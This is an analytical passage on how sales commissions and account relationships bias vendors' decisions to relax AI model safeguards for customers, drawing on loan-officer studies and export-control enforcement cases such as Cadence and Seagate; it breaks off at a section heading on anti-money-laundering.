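Suppose that account staff report everything they know and judge customers fairly well. Of 1,000 applicants, 10 would misuse the adjustment. The account check passes 95% of the honest applicants and 30% of the misusers. These figures are invented, and they give the following averages:

| | Honest | Misusers | Misusers as a share of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
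| All applicants | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| Pass the check | 940.5 | 3 | 0.32% |
| Fail the check | 49.5 | 7 | 12.4% |

The check removes 70% of the misusers and turns away about 50 honest applicants. But misusers still make up 0.32% of those who pass, which is above the 0.2% cut-off from the earlier example, in which legitimate use was worth $100,000 and misuse did $50 million of damage. Approving everyone who passed would produce about $94 million in benefits and $150 million in expected harm. To break even, the check would have to let through no more than about 19% of the misusers.

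The result also depends on how common misusers are among the applicants. If 5 in 1,000 applicants were misusers instead of 10, they would make up about 0.16% of those who passed, and approval would be worthwhile. A vendor that doesn't know the rate among applicants can't tell whether its check is good enough, even if it knows the pass rates exactly.

A second check with the same pass rates would reduce the share from 0.32% to about 0.1% if its errors were independent of the first check's. That condition is hard to meet, because the three misusers who fooled one salesperson would probably fool another who read the same documents and spoke to the same manager. Asking the client named in the application whether it commissioned the test would be a more useful second check.

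Assuming the check stops 70% of misusers is generous, because some misuse comes from customers who were honest when they applied. If 5 of the 10 cases came from a stolen login or a rogue employee at an honest company, those companies should pass at the same 95% rate as other honest companies. On average, 6.25 of the 10 would then get through and make up about 0.66% of approved customers, more than three times the cut-off.

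### Size and spending as stand-ins for low risk

Even if Microsoft's eligibility rule is partly a spending threshold, larger customers may still pose less risk. A large company usually has more to lose from a scandal, more money to pay damages and more security staff. The AI companies' documents cited above do not compare misuse rates by customer size, so the strength of this link is unknown.

Size also adds risk, because every user is another person who might misuse the model or lose a password. If each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing misuse in a year, the chance of at least one case at a customer with n users is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, or 0.05% for 5 users, 0.75% for 75 and about 26% for 3,000. The benefits also grow with the number of users, so a vendor needn't refuse large companies, but it shouldn't treat their size as a sign of safety.

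Some recent work treats heavy use as a reason for closer checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework, apparently Nvidia's, that applies know-your-customer screening to users with high output needs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Google's old $40,000 spending minimum, by contrast, favored customers who spent more.

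A spending rule can look effective even if spending has nothing to do with honesty. Suppose a fifth of the 1,000 applicants have account teams, and misusers are as likely to have one as anyone else. Approving only this group admits 198 honest applicants and 2 misusers. Misusers would still make up 1% of approved customers, and the rule would have shut out 792 honest applicants. But the vendor would see 2 cases of misuse where it might have seen 10, and could easily conclude that the rule was working.

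### Who is left out

Small firms, nonprofits and independent researchers are the most likely to lack an account team, because they rarely spend enough to justify one. In September 2024, Garcia Munoz asked Microsoft for help on behalf of a nonprofit building chatbots about sexual and reproductive health (*Configuring content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, 2024). The filters had flagged some of its material as sensitive in early trials. The nonprofit was not a managed customer and, according to Microsoft's documentation, could not become one.

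A Microsoft moderator confirmed that this ruled out turning the filters off, but suggested adjusting their severity thresholds. That may have been enough for the nonprofit. The thread doesn't mention a formal application or whether the adjustment worked, so this isn't a clear case of false denial. But if the nonprofit had needed the filters off, Microsoft's rule would have prevented it from making its case.

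The rule is especially hard to justify for a customer like this, because a health chatbot with looser filters is unlikely to cause anything near $50 million in damage. If legitimate use were worth $50,000 and misuse would cost $100,000, approval would be worthwhile as long as the chance of misuse was below one in three. A vendor could approve such a customer while knowing very little about it. Account knowledge is more useful when the possible harm is large, but Microsoft applies the same eligibility condition to a sexual-health nonprofit as to a customer planning a far more dangerous use.

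Independent researchers have a different problem, since most of the benefit of their work does not show up in the vendor's revenue. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, describe developers restricting outside evaluators' access over security concerns, leaving them without the information they need. Hurel and colleagues propose matching security controls to the type of access, with time limits and no more access than the work requires. A researcher can accept those conditions without becoming a large customer.

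## How sales pay and targets affect approval

Pay can give account staff a reason to play down a customer's risk, because a customer who can't get a safeguard relaxed may buy less or go to a competitor.

### Commissions, quotas and renewals

People who sell large software systems usually earn a commission, a percentage of each sale. In *The Cost of Comp Plans*, Kwak (2014) describes the typical scheme from his time at two companies that sold such systems. The percentage starts low, rises once the salesperson's total for the quarter or year passes a quota, and keeps rising after that. Companies often set the scale so that someone who exactly meets the quota earns a comfortable income and someone who doubles or triples it earns far more.

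*Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives an example of such a scale, in which a salesperson earns 2% for selling $100,000 of software, 5% at $500,000, 8% at $1 million and up to 25% at $8 million. A $350,000 deal with the same customer and the same risk would therefore earn the salesperson $7,000 at the lowest rate and $87,500 at the highest.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied how salespeople at a leading software vendor responded to a scale like this. According to Kwak, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals, worth around $350,000 on average, that 412 salespeople closed over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later. He also estimated how much extra discount the salesperson gave to close it in the quarter that paid them the most. This gaming cost the vendor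 6% to 8% of its revenue.

The average discount was over 30%, and a reader with 25 years in the industry replied to Kwak that salespeople can rarely give that much without permission from above. The reader thought the main cause was managers pressing to close every possible deal by the end of the quarter. If so, the vendor had an approval step for discounts, and it failed because the approvers had targets too. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) found a similar problem in data from 244 firms. Sales managers close to their own quota had a personal interest in keeping poor performers and lowering those salespeople's quotas, and this interest explained 13% to 15% of such decisions. A sales manager's approval is therefore a weak check on requests for looser safeguards.

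Companies can also set targets for renewals or usage. A security firm may drop a model that keeps refusing to analyse malware, and a customer who pays by the amount of text processed will spend more if the model refuses less. Under these targets, an approval can affect an account executive's pay for as long as the customer stays.

The AI companies' documents cited above don't describe how they pay account staff, so applying this evidence to them assumes that their pay plans resemble those of other software companies. If so, a salesperson will push hardest for an adjustment when a customer makes it a condition of signing in the last week of a quarter. A vendor could test this by comparing its approval rate in the last week of each quarter with its rate in the rest of the quarter.

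The salesperson is almost certain to get the commission, and gets it soon after the sale. Misuse is rare and mostly hurts people outside the sale. It may never come to light, or only years later, when the salesperson may have different accounts or a different employer.

### The salesperson's cut-off

The earlier rule for approving an adjustment compared its benefits with the harm to everyone. A salesperson who cares only about money makes a different comparison. Let c be the commission that depends on approval, p the chance of misuse, q the chance that someone traces the misuse to the person who backed the request, and L what that person would then lose. Approval brings in c whether or not the customer is honest, and costs L with probability pq. It therefore pays when

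c > pqL,

or, after dividing by qL, when p is below c / (qL).

Suppose the commission is $50,000, the chance of tracing is 0.2, and the personal loss, perhaps a job and some future earnings, is $300,000. Then qL is $60,000 and the cut-off is 50,000 / 60,000, or about 83%. The cut-off in the earlier example was 0.2% for a gatekeeper who counted all the harm and about 9% for a vendor that counted only its own losses.

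For a customer with a 1% chance of misuse, the salesperson weighs a $50,000 commission against an expected personal loss of $600, while the expected harm to everyone is $500,000.

The published procedures do not let sales staff make the decision, so 83% is better read as the risk at which a purely selfish salesperson would stop arguing for the customer. It changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Salesperson's cut-off |
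| --- | --- |
| None | 83% |
| The customer would buy nearly as much anyway, so only $5,000 of commission depends on approval | 8% |
| The company takes back the commission if it traces misuse to the salesperson | 71% |
| The company traces every case of misuse | 17% |
| It traces every case and takes back the commission | 14% |
| The salesperson has an even chance of leaving before anyone traces the misuse, which halves q | Above 100%, so any customer will do |
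| No commission depends on approval | 0%, so no customer will do |

Clawback, or taking back the commission, has little effect because the company rarely traces misuse to the salesperson. Better tracing helps more, but even perfect tracing leaves the cut-off far above 0.2%. With q still at 0.2, punishment alone would lower the cut-off to 0.2% only if the personal loss were about $125 million, which no salesperson could pay.

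Reducing the commission that depends on approval is more practical, but a salesperson who gains nothing from approval and might be blamed for misuse has no financial reason to help even a very safe customer. In this example, a commission of about $120 would give the right cut-off, but nobody could set it that precisely. A vendor that removes that commission therefore also needs to give staff another reason to handle good requests, such as a target for answering them on time.

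Clawback can also have side effects. In an experiment described in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020) studied car dealerships, some of which received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets. They report that paying in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5% across 294 dealerships, a loss of $45 million over four months, and gave dealers more reason to game the scheme. This is only a caution, because a clawback for misuse would have a different trigger. A salesperson who would lose a commission if misuse came to light also has a reason to keep quiet about it.

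### Loan officers who earn more by approving

Cole and colleagues tested how pay changes the decisions of people who judge applications. They recruited just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, to assess real applications for small-business loans. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew how the loans had turned out. Each session had six files: four loans in good standing, one that had defaulted and one application the bank had rejected. The officers did not know the mix. Over about a year, they made 14,675 decisions.

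The researchers randomly assigned each officer a pay scheme for each session. The table shows what an officer earned per file, in rupees, under the three main schemes. The break-even column, calculated from these payments, gives the chance of default below which approving pays better than declining.

| Scheme | Approved, loan performs | Approved, loan defaults | Declined | Break-even chance of default | Share of files approved | Share of defaulting loans declined |
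| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 72% | 28% |
| Performance pay | 50 | −100 | 0 | 33% | 69% | 39% |
| Volume pay | 20 | 20 | 0 | None; approving always pays | 84% | 19% |

Loan officers who were paid by volume approved more loans, both good and bad. After adjusting for differences between officers and sessions, Cole and colleagues estimated that volume pay raised approvals by about 8 percentage points over the baseline. Under performance pay, officers read more of each file, and the bank would have made $149 to $176 more per approved loan, or nearly 3% of the median loan of $6,383.

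The evidence is less clear on how much volume pay would have cost the bank. Cole and colleagues write in their introduction that volume pay cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan, but their main results show no significant change. They did find a loss of $166 per approved loan, about 2.6% of the median loan, in sessions where officers had to pay to read most of the file.

The introduction also overstates the effect on risk ratings. It puts the inflation under volume pay at up to 0.3 standard deviations, while the detailed results show about 0.15. Even that smaller effect disappears when the researchers compare the same officer and the same loan under different pay schemes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that volume pay leads to more approvals, but weak evidence that it changes how risky officers think an applicant is.

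Performance pay had a weaker effect when it was delayed. In the sessions where reading cost money, officers who received performance pay immediately bought about 1.2 more sections per file than those on the baseline, while those who received it three months later bought about 0.5 fewer than the baseline. Delay may also have reduced the damage from volume pay. The loss per approved loan fell from $166 to $55, but the difference is only borderline significant. Both effects would probably be stronger at an AI company that withheld part of a commission until a customer had behaved well for two years.

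Performance pay also works only if failures are common enough to distinguish good judgement from luck. In the experiment, one file in six was a known default. Suppose instead that two account executives have 30 customers each. The careless executive's customers each have a 1% chance of misuse, and the careful one's each have a 0.1% chance. The careless executive would see no misuse 74% of the time and the careful one 97% of the time, so their bonuses would usually be identical.

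The loan officers never met the applicants. Separate sales agents collected the paperwork and forwarded it, much as an account team might forward a customer's request. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about how reviewers' pay affects approvals. A company that keeps salespeople out of the decision can still approve too many requests if it pays reviewers more for approving them.

### A US bank that tried commissions

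The officers in India were making decisions that no longer affected a real loan, but Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a change in pay for officers making real loans at one of the largest US commercial banks. In 2005, the bank's New England division moved about half of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus, because the bank wanted them to seek out new business. Half of the bonus formula was based on the total value of an officer's loans, a quarter on the number of loans, and a quarter on the speed of decisions.

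An officer's old personnel computer system determined which scheme applied, and the two groups had made similar decisions on similar applications the year before. Agarwal and Ben-David could therefore compare the groups using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005.

The officers on commission made 31% more loans, mostly by approving applicants they would previously have turned down. They did not bring in significantly more applications, or better ones. Their average loan was 15% larger, and they approved more than the customer asked for in about 17% of cases, compared with about 3.5% in the other group. They made their decisions about three days faster. Defaults within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, from 4.3%.

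The extra risk was not visible in approved borrowers' credit scores or in the interest rates the bank charged them, which were similar in both groups. An officer's rating of an applicant, based partly on an interview, normally influenced the decision. Under commission, its influence fell by about two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while outside credit scores counted for nearly twice as much. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers ignored bad impressions of applicants whose paperwork was good.

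Commission made the bank's officers disregard the kind of soft information that account staff could add, which weakens the case for involving account staff in safeguard decisions.

The bank had two protections that an AI company might also rely on. Loan officers lost the bonus if a later review found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. A committee that included the branch manager made each credit decision, and the manager's pay depended on how well the loans turned out. Neither protection prevented the rise in defaults. The manager may have depended on the loan officer for any information that was not in the file.

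The bank's risk department caught the problem through monthly monitoring. In early 2006, it told management that defaults were higher than expected, and the bank went back to fixed salaries. The bank could detect the problem within a year because about one loan in 20 was defaulting. If an AI company expected three cases of misuse among 1,000 approved customers, the same proportional increase would produce about four, and nobody could distinguish that increase from chance.

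### Why a company might accept this

The bank introduced commissions because its competitors already paid them. *Loan Prospecting* (Heider and Inderst, 2012) models a bank in that position, whose loan officers both find borrowers and report what they learn about them. A large reward for each new loan encourages officers to search harder, but it also gives them a reason to hide bad news about borrowers.

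As competition increases, finding borrowers becomes more important to the bank, the conflict gets worse, and the bank lowers its lending standards. It may also start approving loans on documents alone and treat its officers as "salespeople with steep, volume-based compensation". The bank lends too much in this model, but it is doing the best it can without being able to see what its officers know.

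The model is about loans, where the bank loses money on a bad decision. An AI company bears only part of the harm from misuse, so it has less reason to hold back. It also competes for customers who can switch to another provider. The model therefore gives some reason to expect that, as competition increases, AI companies will pay account staff for sales volume and those staff will become less useful as judges of risk. A company that accepts this could still make good decisions by leaving the judgement of risk entirely to someone other than the account staff.

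Software companies also have a practical reason to keep their pay plans. Kwak guesses that experienced salespeople would see any new plan as an attempt to cut their pay, and that the resentment and departures would cost more than the change saved. A vendor that tolerates losing 6% to 8% of its revenue to gaming is unlikely to rewrite its pay plan over misuse it may never see.

### Google and the Canadian pharmacies

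In August 2011, Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for letting Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, Google had known since 2003 that shipping such drugs to the US was generally illegal. It blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but kept accepting Canadian ones. From 2003 to 2009, its customer support also helped some of them place ads and improve their websites.

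Search Engine Land's *Wired Revisits Story Of Federal Sting & $500M Penalty* describes how this worked for one customer, Whitaker, who was helping the government with its investigation. He used a false name and persuaded Google's advertising representatives to help him alter his pharmacy sites to get them approved. The head of Google Mexico then helped him find a different representative. His next site openly offered RU-486, an abortion drug, and passed Google's policy review on the first attempt. He spent $25,000 on advertisements with that representative's help.

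Google's own staff showed a customer how to get through the company's policy and review. An account executive at an AI company could similarly suggest to a customer how to describe a project on the application form. The reviewer would see a well-written application and have no way of knowing who had shaped it.

The case is weaker evidence about commissions. The Justice Department refers to customer support, and neither account covers how Google paid the people involved. eWeek quotes the prosecutor, Peter Neronha, as saying that Google's co-founder, Larry Page, "knew what was going on", and reports Neronha's view that the problem went beyond a few rogue employees. If senior managers want a group of customers, their staff may help those customers even if they earn no commission.

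Google told the AFP news agency that, with hindsight, it should not have allowed the advertisements (*Google to settle drug probe for $500 million*, 2011). The forfeiture exceeded Google's revenue from the advertisements because it also included the pharmacies' revenue from American customers. But it came eight years after Google first had notice of the problem. In 2009, after it learned of the investigation, Google began requiring pharmacies to get certified by an outside body that inspects them and does not accept Canadian pharmacies.

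### What might hold salespeople back

The 83% figure is based on the assumption that salespeople care only about money, which the evidence from India suggests is too pessimistic. Officers on volume pay lost 20 rupees for each application they declined and faced no penalty for approving a bad one, yet they still declined 16%. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers cared about their reputations or future careers, and point out that these motives are probably stronger in a real job than in an experiment.

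Those motives have limits. In the same experiment, officers from private banks, where promotion probably depends more on performance, normally read more of each file than officers from public banks, but they read much less when paid by volume. At the US bank, long-serving officers responded to commission by approving more applications than newer colleagues did. Agarwal and Ben-David attribute this to long-serving officers having less to fear for their careers. Career concerns may therefore restrain senior account executives least, and these executives are also likely to handle the largest customers.

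Reputation inside the company could be more effective. A salesperson who keeps bringing bad applications to the same reviewer will lose credibility. The reviewer can also notice a false statement within days, so the salesperson is more likely to be caught than if the company waited for misuse to happen. This works only if the reviewer checks salespeople's statements and remembers who made them, which is easier in a small company than in one with thousands of account staff.

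A long relationship with the customer also gives the salesperson something to lose. If misuse would end an account worth another $150,000 in future commissions, the personal loss in the example rises from $300,000 to $450,000, and the cut-off falls from 83% to 56%, which is still very high. Those commissions also give the salesperson a reason to say nothing if the customer starts doing something suspicious a year after approval.

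Commission can also help honest customers. The customer who spent two weeks asking OpenAI about zero data retention might have had an answer sooner if someone there had stood to earn money from it. A salesperson who expects a commission will chase a lost application, find out which document is missing and ask again the next week. But customers who might spend more get more of this help.

The strongest objection is that account staff often just forward a form, as may happen with the upper tier of OpenAI's cyber program. Someone who only forwards requests is unlikely to take the blame for misuse, so q is close to zero and the salesperson has no financial reason to screen anyone. This does little harm if the reviewer knows it and judges every application on its evidence, but it is dangerous if the reviewer assumes the salesperson has already looked into the customer. Microsoft's eligibility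 rule carries a similar risk, because having an account team counts in a customer's favour whether or not the team has considered what the customer would do with looser safeguards.

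## What export control shows

US export law requires companies to turn away some buyers whom their salespeople know well and want to keep. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department regulates exports of military items.

### The seller's duty

BIS sets out what it expects of a seller in two documents, BIS's *Export Compliance Guidelines* and BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its "know your customer" guidance. Together they describe roughly this sequence:

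1. The company classifies the item by comparing its technical specifications with a government list of controlled goods, software and technology.
2. It works out whether it needs a licence, which depends largely on the classification and the destination. Most exports don't need one.
3. It screens the buyer, the end user, the freight forwarder and any intermediary against government lists of restricted parties, once when the order arrives and again before shipping. One of these, the Entity List, names organisations that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Selling to them can require a licence even when the same item could go to another buyer without one.
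4. It asks who will use the item and for what. BIS suggests getting an end-use statement and checking the buyer's address, website and email address.
5. It looks for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, and makes inquiries about any it finds. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers and a customer who declines routine installation.
6. If the inquiries don't settle the concern, it drops the sale or gives BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application, and waits.

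A seller may rely on what the customer tells it unless something looks wrong or a specific rule requires more. The system therefore depends on the seller's staff noticing warning signs, and a seller that wants the sale might prefer not to notice them.

Under the export rules, a company "knows" a fact if it is aware of a high probability that the fact is true, and BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that someone deliberately avoided finding out. BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by having salespeople discourage customers from discussing what the product is for. A company with such a policy would still be liable, and BIS would usually treat the policy as a reason for a harsher penalty. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's, even if that employee never told the compliance department. Exporters therefore have a strong reason to find out what their salespeople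 know.

### Who can stop a shipment

BIS gives "sales in charge of compliance" as an example of a conflict of interest, but it still includes salespeople in the process. It lists them among the staff who may need more than basic training in export rules, and it wants every employee to be able to put a questionable transaction on hold. Only someone with named authority can then release the shipment or stop it permanently.

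In older guidance, BIS noted that sales and marketing staff at some companies did the screening because they knew the recipient firsthand. This is compatible with the newer advice as long as someone else runs the compliance program and makes the final decision.

An AI vendor could copy this arrangement by letting account executives hold a request for looser safeguards but not approve one. The vendor could then act on their doubts without relying on their enthusiasm. But a salesperson who places a hold may lose a commission. BIS recommends that companies make raising concerns part of performance reviews and praise employees who speak up, even when nobody broke a rule. That may not be enough for someone with a large commission at stake.

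These are recommendations. Exporters are liable for violations, but BIS's regulations do not generally require them to have a compliance program.

### Covert purchases

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran the most direct test. Kutz (2009), in *Military And Dual-Use Technology*, told a House subcommittee that GAO investigators had posed as buyers of sensitive equipment, using invented names, rented mailboxes and a front company they had incorporated and given a website.

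Kutz describes 12 cases. In ten of them, the investigators bought the item, including a $735 switch that can detonate a nuclear weapon and a $570 engine-monitoring computer from an F-16 fighter. In another, a distributor lent them two encrypted military radios. In the last, they only got a price quote because the item was expensive, but the seller confirmed that the sale would have gone through. Kutz reports no refusals but doesn't say how many sellers the investigators approached, so we can't calculate a success rate from these cases.

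All of these were domestic sales, and the law did not require sellers to check domestic buyers unless they knew or had reason to know that the item was going abroad. The results are therefore weak evidence about the six steps above. They are better evidence about voluntary checks, which is what most AI vendors rely on when they relax a safeguard. Several sellers had such checks:

| Item | The seller's own check | What happened |
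| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrared flag patches, which identify friendly soldiers at night | Ask for military identification | The seller didn't ask |
| Body-armour vest | Ask for military identification | The seller accepted a forged one. It noticed that the billing and shipping addresses differed, but checked only that the credit card was valid |
| Night-vision scope | Sell only to the military and police | The seller signed up the front company as a reseller |
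| F-16 engine computer | Search public records on the buyer | The search on a person who didn't exist raised no suspicion |
| Gyro chip, which can steer missiles | Train sales staff on export rules and collect an end-user agreement | The seller accepted a false agreement |
| Encrypted radios | Copy the buyer's driving licence | The seller lent the radios free of charge |

In most of these cases the seller collected a document or a statement and did little to check it. The night-vision case is particularly relevant to AI access because the front company avoided the restriction on who could buy by becoming a reseller, and could have obtained many more scopes.

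The radio distributor saw the investigator as a future business partner and offered him a job selling radios on commission. It later admitted it should have checked more carefully. A commercial relationship made this seller less careful, although most of the other sellers dealt with a stranger by email or through a website and did no better.

One manufacturer told GAO that its sale had matched none of BIS's warning signs, and Kutz agreed. A prepared impostor can therefore get past an honest seller who knows what to look for. The investigators also mailed dummy versions of several items to a country known as a transshipment point for terrorist groups and foreign governments, and US officials did not detect them.

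### Cadence

Sales staff at Cadence Design Systems, which sells tools for designing computer chips, knew the real identity of a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had been selling to CSCC since 2002. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (July 2025), CSCC was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American parts in supercomputers that BIS linked to nuclear weapons work. Cadence admitted that its subsidiary then made 56 unlicensed sales and loans to CSCC, worth about $45 million, before stopping in September 2020.

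On the day the university was listed, Cadence's export control officer emailed colleagues that any sales to it would need a licence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees in China kept hiding the connection between CSCC and the university from compliance staff. Those who sold to CSCC received commissions meant to encourage them to meet sales quotas, though the Justice Department doesn't claim that they hid the connection because of the commissions.

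Many people could have raised the alarm. One sales representative's expense report for meals with CSCC named the university twice. Technicians installed equipment on the university's campus, and one described the site as a "military based campus". Much of what Cadence's staff knew was hard information that a reviewer could have confirmed in an afternoon, whereas the loan officers in Argentina had withheld opinions about a borrower's prospects, which a successor might have disputed.

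Screening CSCC's name would have found nothing, because BIS didn't add it to the Entity List as an alias until 2022. Checking its address might have exposed the link to the university. Cadence's customer database listed 54 Beiya Road, which doesn't exist but closely resembles 54 Deya Road, an address on the university's campus.

Finance staff nearly discovered the problem in April 2020, while considering whether to extend credit to CSCC. A credit manager reported that Cadence had never had any financial information on CSCC and that there was "literally nothing about them in English" online. A colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A vice president in finance suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and Cadence exported another $15.6 million to it. The finance staff were asking whether CSCC would pay, and its payment history was reasonable evidence of that.

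The people who let sales proceed included this vice president, who approved at least three transactions, and the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region, who approved two. The regional vice president had told another executive that CSCC designed the supercomputer behind the university's listing, and he described himself as a "good friend" of CSCC's chief executive. In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC, the company under suspicion, for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. The sales continued for another year and a half.

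A change in the export rules eventually led Cadence's US legal team to look more closely at customers, and it found the connection and put CSCC's account on hold. But Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that shared staff with CSCC. One employee called the two "the same customer". A deputy general counsel who was drafting the transfer letters asked whether trouble over equipment on loan to CSCC could affect revenue from a new deal. Moving a decision from sales to the legal department evidently doesn't remove commercial pressure from it. After an internal compliance review, Cadence put Phytium on hold in March 2021, about a week before BIS added Phytium to the Entity List too.

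### Seagate

Seagate, which makes hard drives, sold openly to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and in August 2020 BIS extended the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology if Huawei was involved in the sale. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters* (2023), the only other two makers of hard drives stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate continued, interpreting the rule as covering only the last stage of manufacturing when it covered the whole process.

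In September 2020, Seagate's chief financial officer said publicly that the company was still completing its assessment but didn't think it needed a licence to ship to Huawei. In January 2021, a supplier warned Seagate in writing that using the supplier's equipment could trigger the licence requirement. Seagate kept shipping, and in March it approved a temporary $350 million credit line for Huawei within minutes. By the time it stopped in September 2021, it had sent Huawei 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion.

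BIS does not describe what Seagate's account staff or compliance officers advised. Seagate misjudged whether it needed a licence, and a top executive publicly defended that judgment. Keeping salespeople out of the decision would probably not have changed the outcome.

When Seagate's competitors refused to sell to Huawei, Huawei also became a more valuable customer. Seagate became its only supplier of hard drives, and Seagate's sales to Huawei grew from less than $400 million in 2019 to about $600 million in 2020. AI vendors could face the same temptation, because when cautious vendors turn a customer away, the vendor that interprets its own rules most loosely can take the business.

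Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, about 27% of the value of the sales. BIS called this its largest standalone administrative penalty. Cadence's criminal and civil penalties totaled more than $140 million, about three times the value of its exports to CSCC.

This difference matters for deterrence. For a company that cares only about money and has an even chance of being caught, a penalty on Seagate's scale would cost, on average, about 14% of the value of the illegal sales, so those sales would be profitable at any margin above that. A penalty on Cadence's scale would cost more than 150%, which no profit margin could cover. The calculation leaves out legal costs, lost reputation and the loss of export privileges, which BIS imposed on Seagate but suspended.

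### Diverted AI servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, which makes servers that AI companies use. The three, who include the company's co-founder, are accused of conspiring to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers containing restricted chips to buyers in China (The Standard, *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer*). The indictment alleges that they used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An outside consultant to the company has since pleaded guilty to a role in the scheme (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*).

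In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a technology company in California on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

Apart from the consultant's plea, these are allegations. If they are true, the schemes involved people senior enough to weaken any internal check. A company cannot rely on a compliance department to stop its own owner, so this kind of seller needs an outside check. The dummy servers suggest that even outside inspectors can be fooled when they see only what someone chooses to show them.

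### Missing totals

Enforcement cases start with a violation that somebody discovered. BIS's orders do not give the number of sales that Cadence or Seagate screened or stopped. If salespeople at Cadence had reported 50 other suspicious customers and the company had turned them all away, BIS would have had no reason to include that in its order. The cases therefore can't show how often salespeople conceal what they know, or whether companies that involve sales staff in screening do worse than companies that don't.

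Undiscovered violations may also differ in kind from those that are discovered. Cadence's staff left years of incriminating emails. GAO's investigators bought small quantities from sellers who suspected nothing and learned the truth only because GAO told them, which a real smuggler would not have done.

### How far AI access resembles export

An AI vendor deciding whether to relax a safeguard often has no government list to rely on. It can check whether an applicant is on the Entity List, but most people who would misuse a hacking tool are not on it, and no comparable list of untrustworthy penetration testers exists. The Cadence case suggests that exporters have less of an advantage here than it seems, because even a good list misses a customer who uses another name.

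BIS's warning signs carry over more easily. The equivalents in this table are illustrations and do not come from BIS:

| BIS's warning sign | Possible equivalent in a request for looser safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| The product doesn't fit the buyer's line of business | A marketing agency asks for help exploiting software vulnerabilities |
| The customer doesn't understand the product's performance but still wants it | The applicant can't say which refusals are obstructing its work |
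| The customer declines routine installation or training | The applicant objects to logging and has no confidential data to protect |
| A freight forwarder is the final destination | The applicant resells access and won't say who its users are |
| A new customer shares senior managers with a restricted organisation | The applicant shares managers with a customer that the vendor has removed |

An account executive could spot most of these in ordinary conversation, which is an advantage over a reviewer who sees only a form. But the executive might not report them. Cadence's sales staff kept quiet even though exporters can face fines and criminal charges. An AI vendor mostly sets its own rules for relaxing safeguards, so its staff probably have less to fear from breaking them.

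BIS's rules already reach some AI services. One of its warning signs applies to companies that provide computing power to help train certain advanced AI models for customers based in most foreign countries. BIS advises these companies to ask whether the customer plans to export the model. But its concern is that the trained model will leave the country, not that a customer will misuse a service with looser safeguards.

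Export control and AI sales differ most in what happens after approval. An exporter cannot recall a night-vision scope, and it usually learns little about how the buyer uses it. An AI vendor runs the model itself, so it can record what the customer does as it happens and cut off access within minutes. Mistaken approvals therefore do less harm, which is a good reason to approve some customers whom an exporter in the same position should refuse.

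Cadence's software falls somewhere between the two. After Cadence ended its dealings with three other customers that BIS had put on the Entity List, gaps in its systems still let them download software at various times between 2016 and 2021. Cadence still controlled the licence keys that unlock the software and had stopped giving them to these customers, so they couldn't use most of what they downloaded. An AI vendor could make the same error if it withdrew a customer's approval in one system and left an old access key working in another.

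Withdrawal also can't take back what the customer has already received. Once a model has written a working attack, the customer can copy it and use it elsewhere, much like an exported item. And a vendor that agrees to zero data retention gives up part of its advantage over the exporter.

Exporters do have one advantage over AI vendors, because each order gives them an occasion to recheck the customer. BIS tells exporters to screen the parties again before goods leave, so a customer who places 56 orders creates at least 56 such occasions. An AI customer can send thousands of requests after a single approval. Unless the vendor sets a renewal date, it may have no fixed occasion to check whether the customer has changed.

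## What anti-money-laundering compliance shows

Banking is a closer comparison to AI sales than export control is. Unlike most exporters, a bank keeps dealing with a customer after the first transaction. It can see payments, ask about them and close the account, so it has much the same control over a customer as an AI vendor. The law also requires banks to screen out customers with criminal money, including some their own staff would like to keep. Researchers have tested banks' checks on a much larger scale than export-control checks.

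### How a bank divides the work

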